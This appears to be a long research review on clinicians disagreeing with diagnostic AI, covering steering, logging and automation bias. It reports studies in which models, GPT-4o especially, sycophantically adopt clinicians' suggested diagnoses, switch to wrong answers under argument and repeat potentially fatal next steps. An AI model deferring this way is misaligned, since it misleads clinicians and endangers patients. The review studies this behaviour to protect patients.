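Clinicians rated how much harm each flawed next step could cause, and the published percentages imply that they judged 27 potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these 27 in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with a high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Counting a step after one repeat in 20 runs is a lenient test, and a model may recommend some of these steps on its own. But compared with what each model recommended on its own, GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps rose by 34.2 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by about half a point at most.

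Clinicians will find it hard to notice when their opinion has steered the content of a model's answer. They can see the agreement in a reply like "you're right, this is heart failure", but a ranked list of diagnoses with supporting findings looks much the same whether or not their opinion influenced it. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the influence either, since models often don't mention hints that changed their answers. To detect steering in a particular case, the clinician would have to start a new conversation and describe the patient without giving an opinion.

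The doctor treating the breathless woman might write, "I think this is heart failure, but it could be pneumonia or asthma." This message doesn't mention a clot in the lungs, which might make the model less likely to suggest one. The doctor would then get back a list that resembles their own and could take it as confirmation that they had considered everything important. Yet a second opinion is most valuable when the doctor has not thought of the correct diagnosis.

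### When a clinician argues with the model

In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose one diagnosis and then presented a clinician's argument against it. If the model had chosen wrongly, the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis. If it had chosen correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The table shows how often some of the models switched to the clinician's diagnosis. The last column divides the first percentage by the second:

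| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | about 27% | about 6% | about 4 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |

The ratio is a likelihood ratio. If a clinician and a model disagree and one of them is right, the model's changing its answer multiplies the odds that the clinician is right by this ratio. A clinician who persuades GPT-4o has learned almost nothing about who was right, because GPT-4o changes its answer for nearly everyone. GPT-5 with reasoning changes its answer much less often, so its agreement after an argument is better evidence that the clinician is right.

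A model's refusal to switch is also evidence about whether the clinician is right, but its strength depends on the model. GPT-5 without reasoning refused to switch after 14% of correct arguments and 54% of wrong ones, so a refusal cut the odds that the clinician was right to about a quarter of their previous value. GPT-5 with reasoning refused after most correct and most wrong arguments, so a refusal reduced the odds by only about a fifth. It kept most of its wrong diagnoses, though a clinician might mistake its persistence for well-founded confidence.

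Giving reasons had opposite effects on two models. When the clinician suggested a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned its correct answer in 46% of runs if the clinician gave reasons and 17% if they gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of runs with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that some models may examine an explicit argument more critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement.

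The arguments in these experiments were short and well written, unlike many messages typed during a shift. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current models. The differences within the GPT-5 family show that even changing the reasoning setting can affect the rates.

### What made the models harder to steer

More reasoning reduced the flawed list's effect on some models. Without reasoning, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis 10.4 percentage points less often when given the flawed list. At higher reasoning settings, the drop was only 1.7 to 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern.

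Clinicians can also tell the model that they are unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested this with three models by adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input. GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when it worked alone and 65.1% when it was given the flawed list. Adding the statement eliminated this gap. The models still benefited from the expert's list when the statement was included.

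The statement also made the models repeat harmful steps less consistently, but it did not reliably stop them from repeating the most dangerous ones. Without any protective wording, GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. With the statement, a system instruction describing the user as inexperienced, or both, it repeated 37.0% to 51.9% of them at least once.

A third approach is to run the model many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. On average across the 21 variants, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful steps that experts had suggested. The approach works because models often repeat a harmful suggestion in some runs and not others. It can't remove a suggestion that a model repeats nearly every time, and even with this filter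 GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps. A busy clinician is unlikely to ask the same question 20 times, so the software would have to do it.

Agreement between several answers from one model is also weaker evidence than agreement between several doctors. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had language models write opinions in the roles of different specialists and then combine them into one report. The combined reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion, but Bokov and colleagues warn against using consensus as a measure of quality, since pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. The specialists' opinions all came from the same model, so they may share the same gaps in knowledge.

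Finally, the clinician can ask for the model's answer before giving their own opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that readily defer to the user. It prevents the clinician from influencing the model's answer, but seeing that answer first may sway the clinician.

### Asking the model first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google or a medical reference site, then gave their answers to the model and could revise them. The software could also show both groups a table comparing the physician's diagnoses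 with the model's.

Physicians who consulted the model first scored 85% on average, and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that the second group scored with conventional resources before consulting the model. Part of the second group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

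The order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, where the model-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). In the second-opinion group, physicians' scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by a single point.

Everett and colleagues then looked at a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. When the physician had answered first, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the model had answered first, the overlap was complete in only 3%. In both groups, the model had instructions to analyze the case independently.

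Lopez and colleagues found a similar effect when they reused diagnoses and next steps that physicians had written in this trial. GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the physician in 8.3% of runs when it wasn't shown the physician's answer and 79.4% when it was. Content steering therefore occurs with physicians' own answers as well as with lists that researchers constructed from journal cases, although GPT-4o is more easily steered than most of the other models tested.

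In both groups, at least 96% of physicians said that seeing the model's recommendations increased their confidence in their own list of possible diagnoses, so they probably found the agreement reassuring. For those who had answered first, some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

In a review that Bihorac describes, W. Michael Brode recommends that clinicians form an assessment before consulting AI. A clinician can write down a diagnosis and still ask for the model's before revealing it. Bihorac suggests that hospitals test a tool this way before buying it, with the physician and the AI each recording an impression before either is shown the other's.

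But committing to a diagnosis first does not necessarily make clinicians more accurate. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI's advice became progressively less reliable. Entering their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. An independent first answer can reveal a disagreement with the AI, but the physician still has to decide which answer is right.

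### Why useful disagreement is hard to accept

A model that always agreed with the physician would be exactly as accurate as the physician, so a more accurate model has to disagree sometimes. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that a prediction matching the physician's view adds little, while one that conflicts with it could correct a mistake but is hard to accept. Physicians don't know how to incorporate information that contradicts what they believe, so making a model more accurate may not improve their decisions.

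The first half of the dilemma is somewhat overstated. Independent agreement does not change the diagnosis, but it can justify stopping a series of tests or starting a risky treatment sooner. In the invented example, it raised the probability that the doctor was right from 70% to 95%. The second half is more serious, because a doctor with a wrong diagnosis benefits only by changing it.

How much weight a disagreement deserves depends partly on how accurate each side usually is. For any set of cases,

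share where only the model is right − share where only the clinician is right = model's accuracy − clinician's accuracy

Cases where both are right count equally towards the accuracy of each, so the more accurate side is right more often when the two disagree. In the invented example, only the model is right in 24% of cases and only the doctor in 14%. This difference of 10 percentage points equals the difference between the model's accuracy of 80% and the doctor's of 70%.

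The same model can therefore deserve more weight from one physician than from another. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a system, PULSE, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 57% of them, compared with 35% on average for junior specialists and 66% for one senior specialist. In cases of disagreement, PULSE was more likely to be right than a junior specialist but slightly less likely than the senior specialist. With only one senior specialist and 82 cases, that last difference could be due to chance.

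Five of the junior specialists then reviewed PULSE's answers and could change their own. When they had been wrong and PULSE's answer was different, they corrected themselves in 35.4% to 47.2% of cases, depending on the specialist. PULSE was wrong in 43% of all cases, so its answer may often have been wrong in these cases too, and the correction rates may not mean that the specialists rejected good advice. The rates may therefore not be comparable with relative AI reliance (RAIR), which counts only cases where the model was right.

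In the remote visits, reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as better in 20.8% of visits and the physicians' decisions as better in 11.3%. If the two were equally good whenever they agreed, the AI was better in about half of the disagreements, the physician in about a quarter, and neither in the remaining quarter. The system withheld its recommendations when its confidence was low, which gave it some advantage in this comparison. The results also show that an AI and a physician can disagree about treatment without either being wrong.

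The medical reference company Epocrates summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI on various tasks. Working together improved results when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. People who are less accurate than an AI can still improve by using it, as the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did, but they may also overrule it when it is right.

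Average accuracy doesn't show whether the doctor or the model is right about one patient, because the doctor may know a decisive fact that the model doesn't account for, such as that a blood sample was mislabelled. But clinicians tend to find too many such exceptions.

### Wrong advice from a model or a colleague

Training clinicians to evaluate AI might help them resolve disagreements. The wrong diagnosis of ALS, supported by a test nobody had performed, came from a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, by Qazi and colleagues (2026). Bihorac reports that all 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. Half had access to accurate suggestions throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

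Physicians with access to the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with accurate suggestions averaged 84.9%. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, which the trial estimates at 14 after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

The effect on the cases with planted errors was probably larger than either figure. If the errors affected only those three cases, a difference of 11.6 points across all six means about 23 points on the three, or 28 with the adjusted estimate.

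In the trial, 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from convincing errors. The training may still have helped, but every physician took the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Everyone also had access to AI, so the scores cannot show whether physicians would have done better without it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. If a respected specialist had suggested ALS and cited the same invented test, some physicians might have accepted that too. To show that the problem is specific to AI, researchers would have to present the same wrong advice as coming from a person.

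Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already done this in *Do as AI say*. They gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice*, the participants were 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who had less experience with X-rays. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, which supports the reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

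The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, while the less experienced physicians did not. So a physician's opinion of the source may not predict how well they resist its mistakes. In a later study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice labelled as AI more highly than advice labelled as human. All the advice in that study was correct, so it doesn't show whether the label affects how physicians respond to mistakes.

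A randomised study from October 2026 also found that the label made little difference. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. This supports the reply less strongly than Gaube and colleagues' experiment does, because physicians could adopt advice from the two sources equally often overall and still differ in how well they recognise wrong advice. Detecting that difference requires separate adoption rates for right and wrong advice, as with RAIR and relative self-reliance (RSR).

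Physicians may treat wrong advice in much the same way whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague, but experiments that change only the label leave out other differences between the two. A specialist who is unsure may hesitate or ask to examine the patient, while a language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a correct one. If many hospitals use the same model, a flaw in it can mislead doctors in all of them.

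### Pressure on the doctor who disagrees

A doctor who overrules a model also has to consider how others will judge the decision if it turns out badly. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research that presented mock jurors with simulated malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had detected the cancer, 78.7% of jurors found against the radiologist. In both cases, jurors were less likely to find against the radiologist when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

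The jurors' reaction may be fair, since a radiologist who missed something that an AI detected may have been careless. But the jurors knew that the AI had been right and that the patient had been harmed. When a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, there is usually no injury and no lawsuit. Legal risk therefore pushes doctors towards acting on an alert even when most alerts are false. In the earlier example of a disease affecting 2% of patients, 98 of the 116 alerts were false, and a doctor worried about being sued might order further tests for all 116 patients.

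Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries about this kind of defensive medicine because it raises costs and makes patients anxious. Fewer jurors found against the radiologist when they saw data on how often the AI made mistakes. His team also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, though doctors may not have time to do it.

The results come from mock juries, and Bettelheim notes that few legal precedents address how AI affects malpractice liability. The law may also change. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for legislation to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

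Patients may react to a disagreement too. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Participants found Dr. Alex's assessment more credible when an AI assistant agreed with the recommendation. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. A brief session with a simulated therapist is very different from a hospital consultation, but doctors who expect a similar reaction may be reluctant to tell patients that an AI disagreed with them.

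Pressure from other clinicians can have the opposite effect. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians to evaluate a physician who used no generative AI, used it as the main decision-making tool, or used it to verify a decision. The clinicians rated the physician who relied mainly on AI as less skilled than the one who did not use it. They rated the physician who used AI only for verification between the two. A doctor who changes a diagnosis because of a model may therefore lose standing with colleagues, but keeping the diagnosis may weaken the doctor's position in court if the model was right.

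## How a clinician can tell that a model or an intuition is misleading

A doctor has to resolve a disagreement with a model before the outcome is clear, often within minutes, while jurors, colleagues and patients judge it afterward. Research on how clinicians rely on models suggests a short procedure. The clinician starts it before reading the model's answer, and the later steps depend on whether that answer matches the clinician's own. The evidence for the steps comes from separate studies, none of which tested the whole sequence.

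### Before reading the model's answer

Before seeing the model's answer, the clinician writes down the most likely diagnosis, a rough probability for it, and any alternative that would be dangerous to miss. For the breathless woman, the note might read "heart failure 75%, pneumonia 15%, clot 10%". This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own towards it. The note also lets the clinician check later how much the model changed their judgement, which is hard to remember accurately.

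Requiring clinicians to give their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to keep people from automatically accepting a machine's output. The evidence for it is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, reviews research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three cognitive forcing measures failed, particularly among participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

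In the heart-sound experiment that Bihorac cites, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people detect malfunctions in a diagnostic AI (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it.

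Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering before seeing the AI's advice gave no overall advantage. In the last block, participants who answered first did worse (52%) than those who saw the advice first (65%). The AI was wrong about all ten recordings in that block, so anyone who changed an answer to match it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The researchers also mismatched the sound and its visual display in that block, which makes the difference between the groups hard to interpret.

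Writing down an answer therefore doesn't stop a clinician from abandoning it, but the clinician can use it in the later steps. Writing it down may also help the clinician remember the patient, since AHRQ notes that people retain information better when they generate it themselves. Sánchez recommends a similar routine called "calibrated reliance", in which the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the model's output as one item of evidence and verifies any disagreement. Nobody has shown that this routine improves patients' outcomes.

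### On reading it

The clinician then asks which facts the model lacked, such as the woman's posture or her daughter's remark, to avoid treating its output as if it covered everything known about the patient. The study of bleeding patients showed that doctors' decisions can contain information a score lacks, but clinicians also tend to find too many exceptions. A missing fact should therefore count only if the clinician can say which diagnosis it favours and roughly how strongly.

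A model may also mislead when the patient differs from the people it was built on. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2026) advises doctors to ask which population a tool was trained and validated on, how its performance varies with age, language and other characteristics, and what happens when it is wrong. In the heart-sound experiment, for example, the instructions described an AI trained on recordings from people aged 21 or younger, so its 96% accuracy would be little evidence of how well it works on a 74-year-old's heart.

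There is good evidence that models often do worse in new settings. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, describes tools whose performance dropped when researchers tested them prospectively at several sites, although the tools still reduced deaths among high-risk patients. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that had an area under the curve of only 0.63 in an independent test. These studies don't show that a clinician can tell at the bedside which patients the model will get wrong.

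Finally, the clinician checks the model's stated reasons against the patient. This can expose invented or mistaken evidence, but only if the clinician makes the effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with language models. The clinicians typically scanned the output for a single confirming cue and moved on. It would be better to spend those few seconds looking for the strongest finding against the answer.

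### If the answers differ

When a model and a clinician disagree, the clinician can check for a finding that would be likely under one diagnosis and unlikely under the other. This helps the clinician avoid accepting the model's answer because it is fluent or rejecting it because it is unwelcome. The finding has to be available before the decision is due and independent of both opinions. For example, an X-ray report that reads "consistent with heart failure, as queried" may partly repeat the diagnosis the doctor suggested when requesting the X-ray.

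Some clinicians settle disagreements with a model by negotiating. *Redefining intelligence* (Van Voorst, 2025), an ethnographic study of four hospitals, quotes a cardiologist whose software lists the heart patients she should call that morning. She says, "we negotiate, me and my digital colleague here". If a doctor puts the probability of a clot at 10% and a model puts it at 70%, measuring the patient's calves is more useful than settling on 40%. Averaging the two estimates can be sensible when there is nothing more to learn.

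The main support for this step is the logic of diagnosis. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 physicians to think aloud while making decisions about patients with sepsis. Sometimes the physicians did more than accept or reject an AI's advice, and used its information to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions in the case. A think-aloud study can't establish whether their decisions improved.

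Sometimes no decisive fact is available in time. The doctor can then choose the action that would do the least harm if the diagnosis were wrong and set a time to reassess the patient. Alternatively, the doctor can ask a colleague who has seen neither the model's answer nor the doctor's.

### If the answers match

When the model agrees with the clinician, the clinician can check whether the model's input already included their view. There is strong evidence that language models adopt diagnoses from their input, but it is unknown how much this check improves decisions.

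A suspected diagnosis can reach the model even if the clinician never types it. A referral letter may say "query heart failure", and a new prescription for a diuretic (a water tablet) suggests the same diagnosis. To test the model's agreement, the clinician can start a new conversation, enter only the findings, and ask for the diagnosis and the best evidence against it. With a risk score, the clinician can check whether its inputs are the same findings that led them to the diagnosis.

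### A clot in one patient, heart failure in another

Suppose the breathless woman's doctor follows this procedure. The doctor has written down a 75% probability of heart failure and a 10% probability of a clot in the lungs, and the woman's CoDE-HF score is 62. The doctor then gives a language model the triage note, vital signs and blood results, but not the doctor's own opinion. The model ranks a clot first because the note mentions a hip operation two weeks ago and breathlessness that began suddenly.

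The score adds little support because the doctor has already counted several of its inputs. Its blood test doesn't distinguish the two diagnoses well, because a large clot also strains the heart. The doctor had read about the operation but given it no further thought. The daughter now confirms it and says her mother was fine yesterday.

Both ankles are swollen, but the left calf is 3 centimetres larger around than the right. If such a difference is five times as common in similar patients with a clot as in those without one (an invented figure), it raises the doctor's estimate from 10% to about 36%, even before taking the operation into account. Missing a clot at that probability would be far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The doctor orders a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs, which shows a clot, and starts treatment after discussing the risk of bleeding with the surgeons.

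In the variant, the model gives the same answer for the same reasons, but the woman says her hip operation was two years ago. Somebody had typed "weeks" instead of "years" in her note. She has been waking breathless for several nights, since her diuretics ran out, and her calves are the same size. A bedside ultrasound shows fluid in both lungs. The doctor keeps the diagnosis of heart failure, corrects the note, gives her a diuretic and plans to reassess her within the hour. If she isn't improving, the doctor will order the CT scan.

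The model's conclusion in the variant was reasonable given a false statement about the patient. If the doctor enters the corrected findings, the model may well switch to heart failure, but its agreement would add little because the ultrasound has already shown the fluid.

Walla's *הרופאים שלחו אותו הביתה* ("The doctors sent him home"), an Israeli news report from December 2026, describes a patient for whom ChatGPT flagged a possible blood clot, which Rambam hospital in Haifa later found. Stories like this show that a model can identify what doctors miss, but not how often ChatGPT flags a clot in people who don't have one, because those cases rarely make the news.

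### Warning signs

Certain patterns in a clinician's own behaviour should prompt a second look:

| Warning sign | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| The clinician changes a diagnosis without learning a new fact about the patient | The model's fluency or reputation was persuasive, not the evidence |
| The model's answer changes when the clinician leaves out their own opinion | Content steering |
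| The model cites a test or event that the clinician cannot find in the records | The evidence is invented or comes from a mistaken entry |
| The clinician has a strong hunch in a setting where they seldom learn the outcome | Confidence has grown without the feedback that builds skill |
| The clinician cannot name a finding that would change their mind | They have stopped testing the diagnosis |
| The clinician overrides the model because "this patient is different", but the difference favours neither diagnosis | They are treating a minor exception as a broken leg |
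| The clinician stops using a tool after one memorable mistake | Their trust has fallen further than the tool's accuracy justifies |

A clinician can trust a model too little in some cases and too much in others. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, yet accept wrong suggestions that fit what they already believe.

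In some of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected. A tool that is 90% accurate gets about one patient in ten wrong, so a single mistake is weak evidence that it has deteriorated.

Clinicians' growing doubt about their own judgement can also be a sign that a model is misleading them. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who gave their own answers first became less confident in them as the AI deteriorated, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy led participants to question themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked whether the system had changed.

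None of these signs proves that a judgement is wrong. A GP who feels alarmed about a child and can't say why may be right, as some of the Flemish clinicians were. The sensible response is to examine the child again or arrange a follow-up.

### Keeping a log

Clinicians need written records to know how well they use a model. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw every patient's outcome but had to keep the counts in their heads, and they did not learn that the AI's labels were meaningless. A table of recovery rates among treated and untreated patients would have made the error easier to find.

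A useful log records the clinician's first diagnosis and its probability, whether the model had seen that diagnosis, the model's answer, the final decision, any fact that changed the clinician's mind, and the eventual outcome. The clinician should log every case, or every fifth one, because memorable cases are not typical. Suppose the first 200 cases look like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
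|---|---|---|
| Clinician's first answer right | 140 | 16 |
| Clinician's first answer wrong | 24 | 20 |

The clinician switched to the model's answer in 15 of the 24 cases where only the model was right, so the relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 62.5%. The clinician kept their own answer in 8 of the 16 cases where only they were right, so the relative self-reliance (RSR) is 50%.

If nothing changed in the other cases, consulting the model raised the number of correct diagnoses from 156 to 163, because the clinician gained 15 and lost 8. Always following the model would have given 164, and perfect choices about when to follow it would have given 180. The clinician's choices were therefore no better than always following the model.

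These figures are imprecise. With only 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the RSR runs from roughly 25% to 75%, and the interval for the RAIR runs from roughly 40% to 80%. Measuring the RSR to within about 10 percentage points would take nearly 100 cases where only the clinician was right, or about 1,200 logged cases at the same rate. A department could reach that number by pooling its logs, though the average might hide large differences between colleagues.

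Until then, the clinician can learn more by rereading the eight cases where they abandoned a correct answer. If six of those cases have no entry for a fact that changed the clinician's mind, the first warning sign in the table applies and is the one to watch for.

Clinicians can also use the log to check their calibration. Suppose a clinician recorded a probability of about 80% in 50 cases and was right in 31, or 62%. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so when this clinician records 80%, the true probability is probably closer to 60%.

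Calculating the figures separately for different periods is useful because reliance changes with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that among the radiologists who disagreed most with the AI, disagreement fell at first and later partly recovered. They suggest that these radiologists may have deferred too much early on and then judged more independently. It also makes sense to start a new count when the model is updated.

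### Errors the clinician and the model share

Neither RAIR nor RSR covers the 20 cases in which both were wrong. Suppose the clinician and the model gave the same wrong diagnosis in 14 of them. They would have agreed on 154 patients and been wrong about 9% of them. At the time, these 14 cases would have looked the same as the 140 in which both were right. A clinician who reviewed only disagreements would look at the other 46 cases and miss all 14 of these errors.

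Clinicians can find such errors only by checking outcomes, so the log should include a date for reviewing later test results, specialists' letters and readmissions. If a patient doesn't come back, the outcome should count as unknown, because assuming the clinician and the model were right would make both look more accurate than they are.

A clinician and a model can often make the same error even when the clinician has not seen the model's answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if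 they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if they could not.

The 17-percentage-point difference might reflect automation bias, but it could be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, about 70% of the matching errors would have occurred without the suggestion. Logging the model as the cause of every mistake it shares with a clinician would therefore overstate its influence.

The assistant's design may explain some of the overlap. Its only information about the patient came from the conversation, which depended on the doctor's questions. If the doctor never asked about a recent operation, the assistant would lack that information too. The researchers had also chosen difficult cases, so shared errors are probably rarer in ordinary practice. The assistant still helped overall. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations with its suggestions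 and 62.3% without them.

### Training and structured workflows

Training alone may not protect clinicians, since a 20-hour course on AI did not stop the physicians in Lahore from being misled by planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial by the same group that added a warning at the moment of decision. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with the average accuracy rating from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

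This is one of the more encouraging results, but it doesn't show that the warning made physicians more careful, because the ratings also gave them more evidence about the diagnosis in the form of three further models' combined opinion. The trial also never tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately. Half the recommendations contained errors, far more than a hospital should expect from a tool it has chosen to use. If errors were rare, a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms, and physicians might start to ignore them.

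Teaching exercises have produced some promising but weaker results. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose, but the gain may have come from the chatbot's answers, so it doesn't show that the lecture taught students to judge those answers.

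Changing how clinicians address a model may also help. Rahdari and colleagues found that clinicians engaged more critically when the language model took the role of a specialist and they had to send it a formal clinical note. To write the note, the clinician must first organise the findings. The study had only 12 participants, too few to show that this approach improves diagnosis.

Penda, a healthcare provider in Kenya, built a similar check into its records system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI that reviews the clinician's entries and shows a red alert for serious concerns. The clinician must acknowledge the alert but may leave the decision unchanged. Penda coached its staff to trigger the review before taking the next step with a patient, and told each clinician how often they left cases "in red" compared with their colleagues.

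This feedback addresses clinicians' tendency to ignore good advice, and Penda had reviewed the alerts and found them generally of high quality. But because it measures agreement with the AI, a clinician who obeyed every alert, including the wrong ones, would have a perfect record. A fairer report would also include how often clinicians correctly left an alert in red, the equivalent of the RSR.

The strongest evidence for a structured workflow comes from breast screening. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Screening is a narrow, repetitive task, so the approach may not transfer to open-ended diagnosis. In another trial Sánchez describes,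 physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

### Time pressure and fatigue

Even a short procedure takes time, and a doctor with 20 patients waiting can't follow every step for each of them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before consulting the model spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, about a minute longer than those who consulted it first, although the difference could be due to chance. In the Spanish simulations, the AI assistant lengthened consultations by 10.7%.

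Tired doctors may stop consulting the model. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested a tool called SHAKED in an emergency department for four weeks (summarised by Yesil, 2026, in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*). Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

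With that hourly effect, a doctor who had a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but other causes are possible, such as a busier department or a different mix of patients later in the shift. Doctors still used the tool selectively and were especially likely to open it for radiology consultations.

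AHRQ warns that automation bias is stronger under time pressure and heavy workloads. A tired doctor who opens the tool may therefore check its answer less carefully. Doctors can reasonably reserve the full procedure for decisions that are hard to reverse and answers that surprise them. For routine patients, writing down a first diagnosis may be all that is practical.

A hospital can detect some failures more easily than an individual clinician can. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor models across many patients, for instance by tracking changes in how common a condition is. A doctor who sees three of a model's errors in a month may dismiss them, while a hospital that collects reports from 50 doctors could notice that most of the errors involve the same scanner.

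### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician's first answer is a useful check on the model only while the clinician can still diagnose without it. The best-known evidence that this ability can decline is a 2025 study of colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that after AI came into routine use, doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI, down from 28.4% before.

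That is six fewer patients in every 100, or about a fifth of the original rate. But the study compared two periods, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could have contributed. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs further testing. Newer evidence is indirect. In the heart-sound experiment, confidence fell but accuracy did not, and the experiment used only 40 recordings, too few to show what years of assistance might do.

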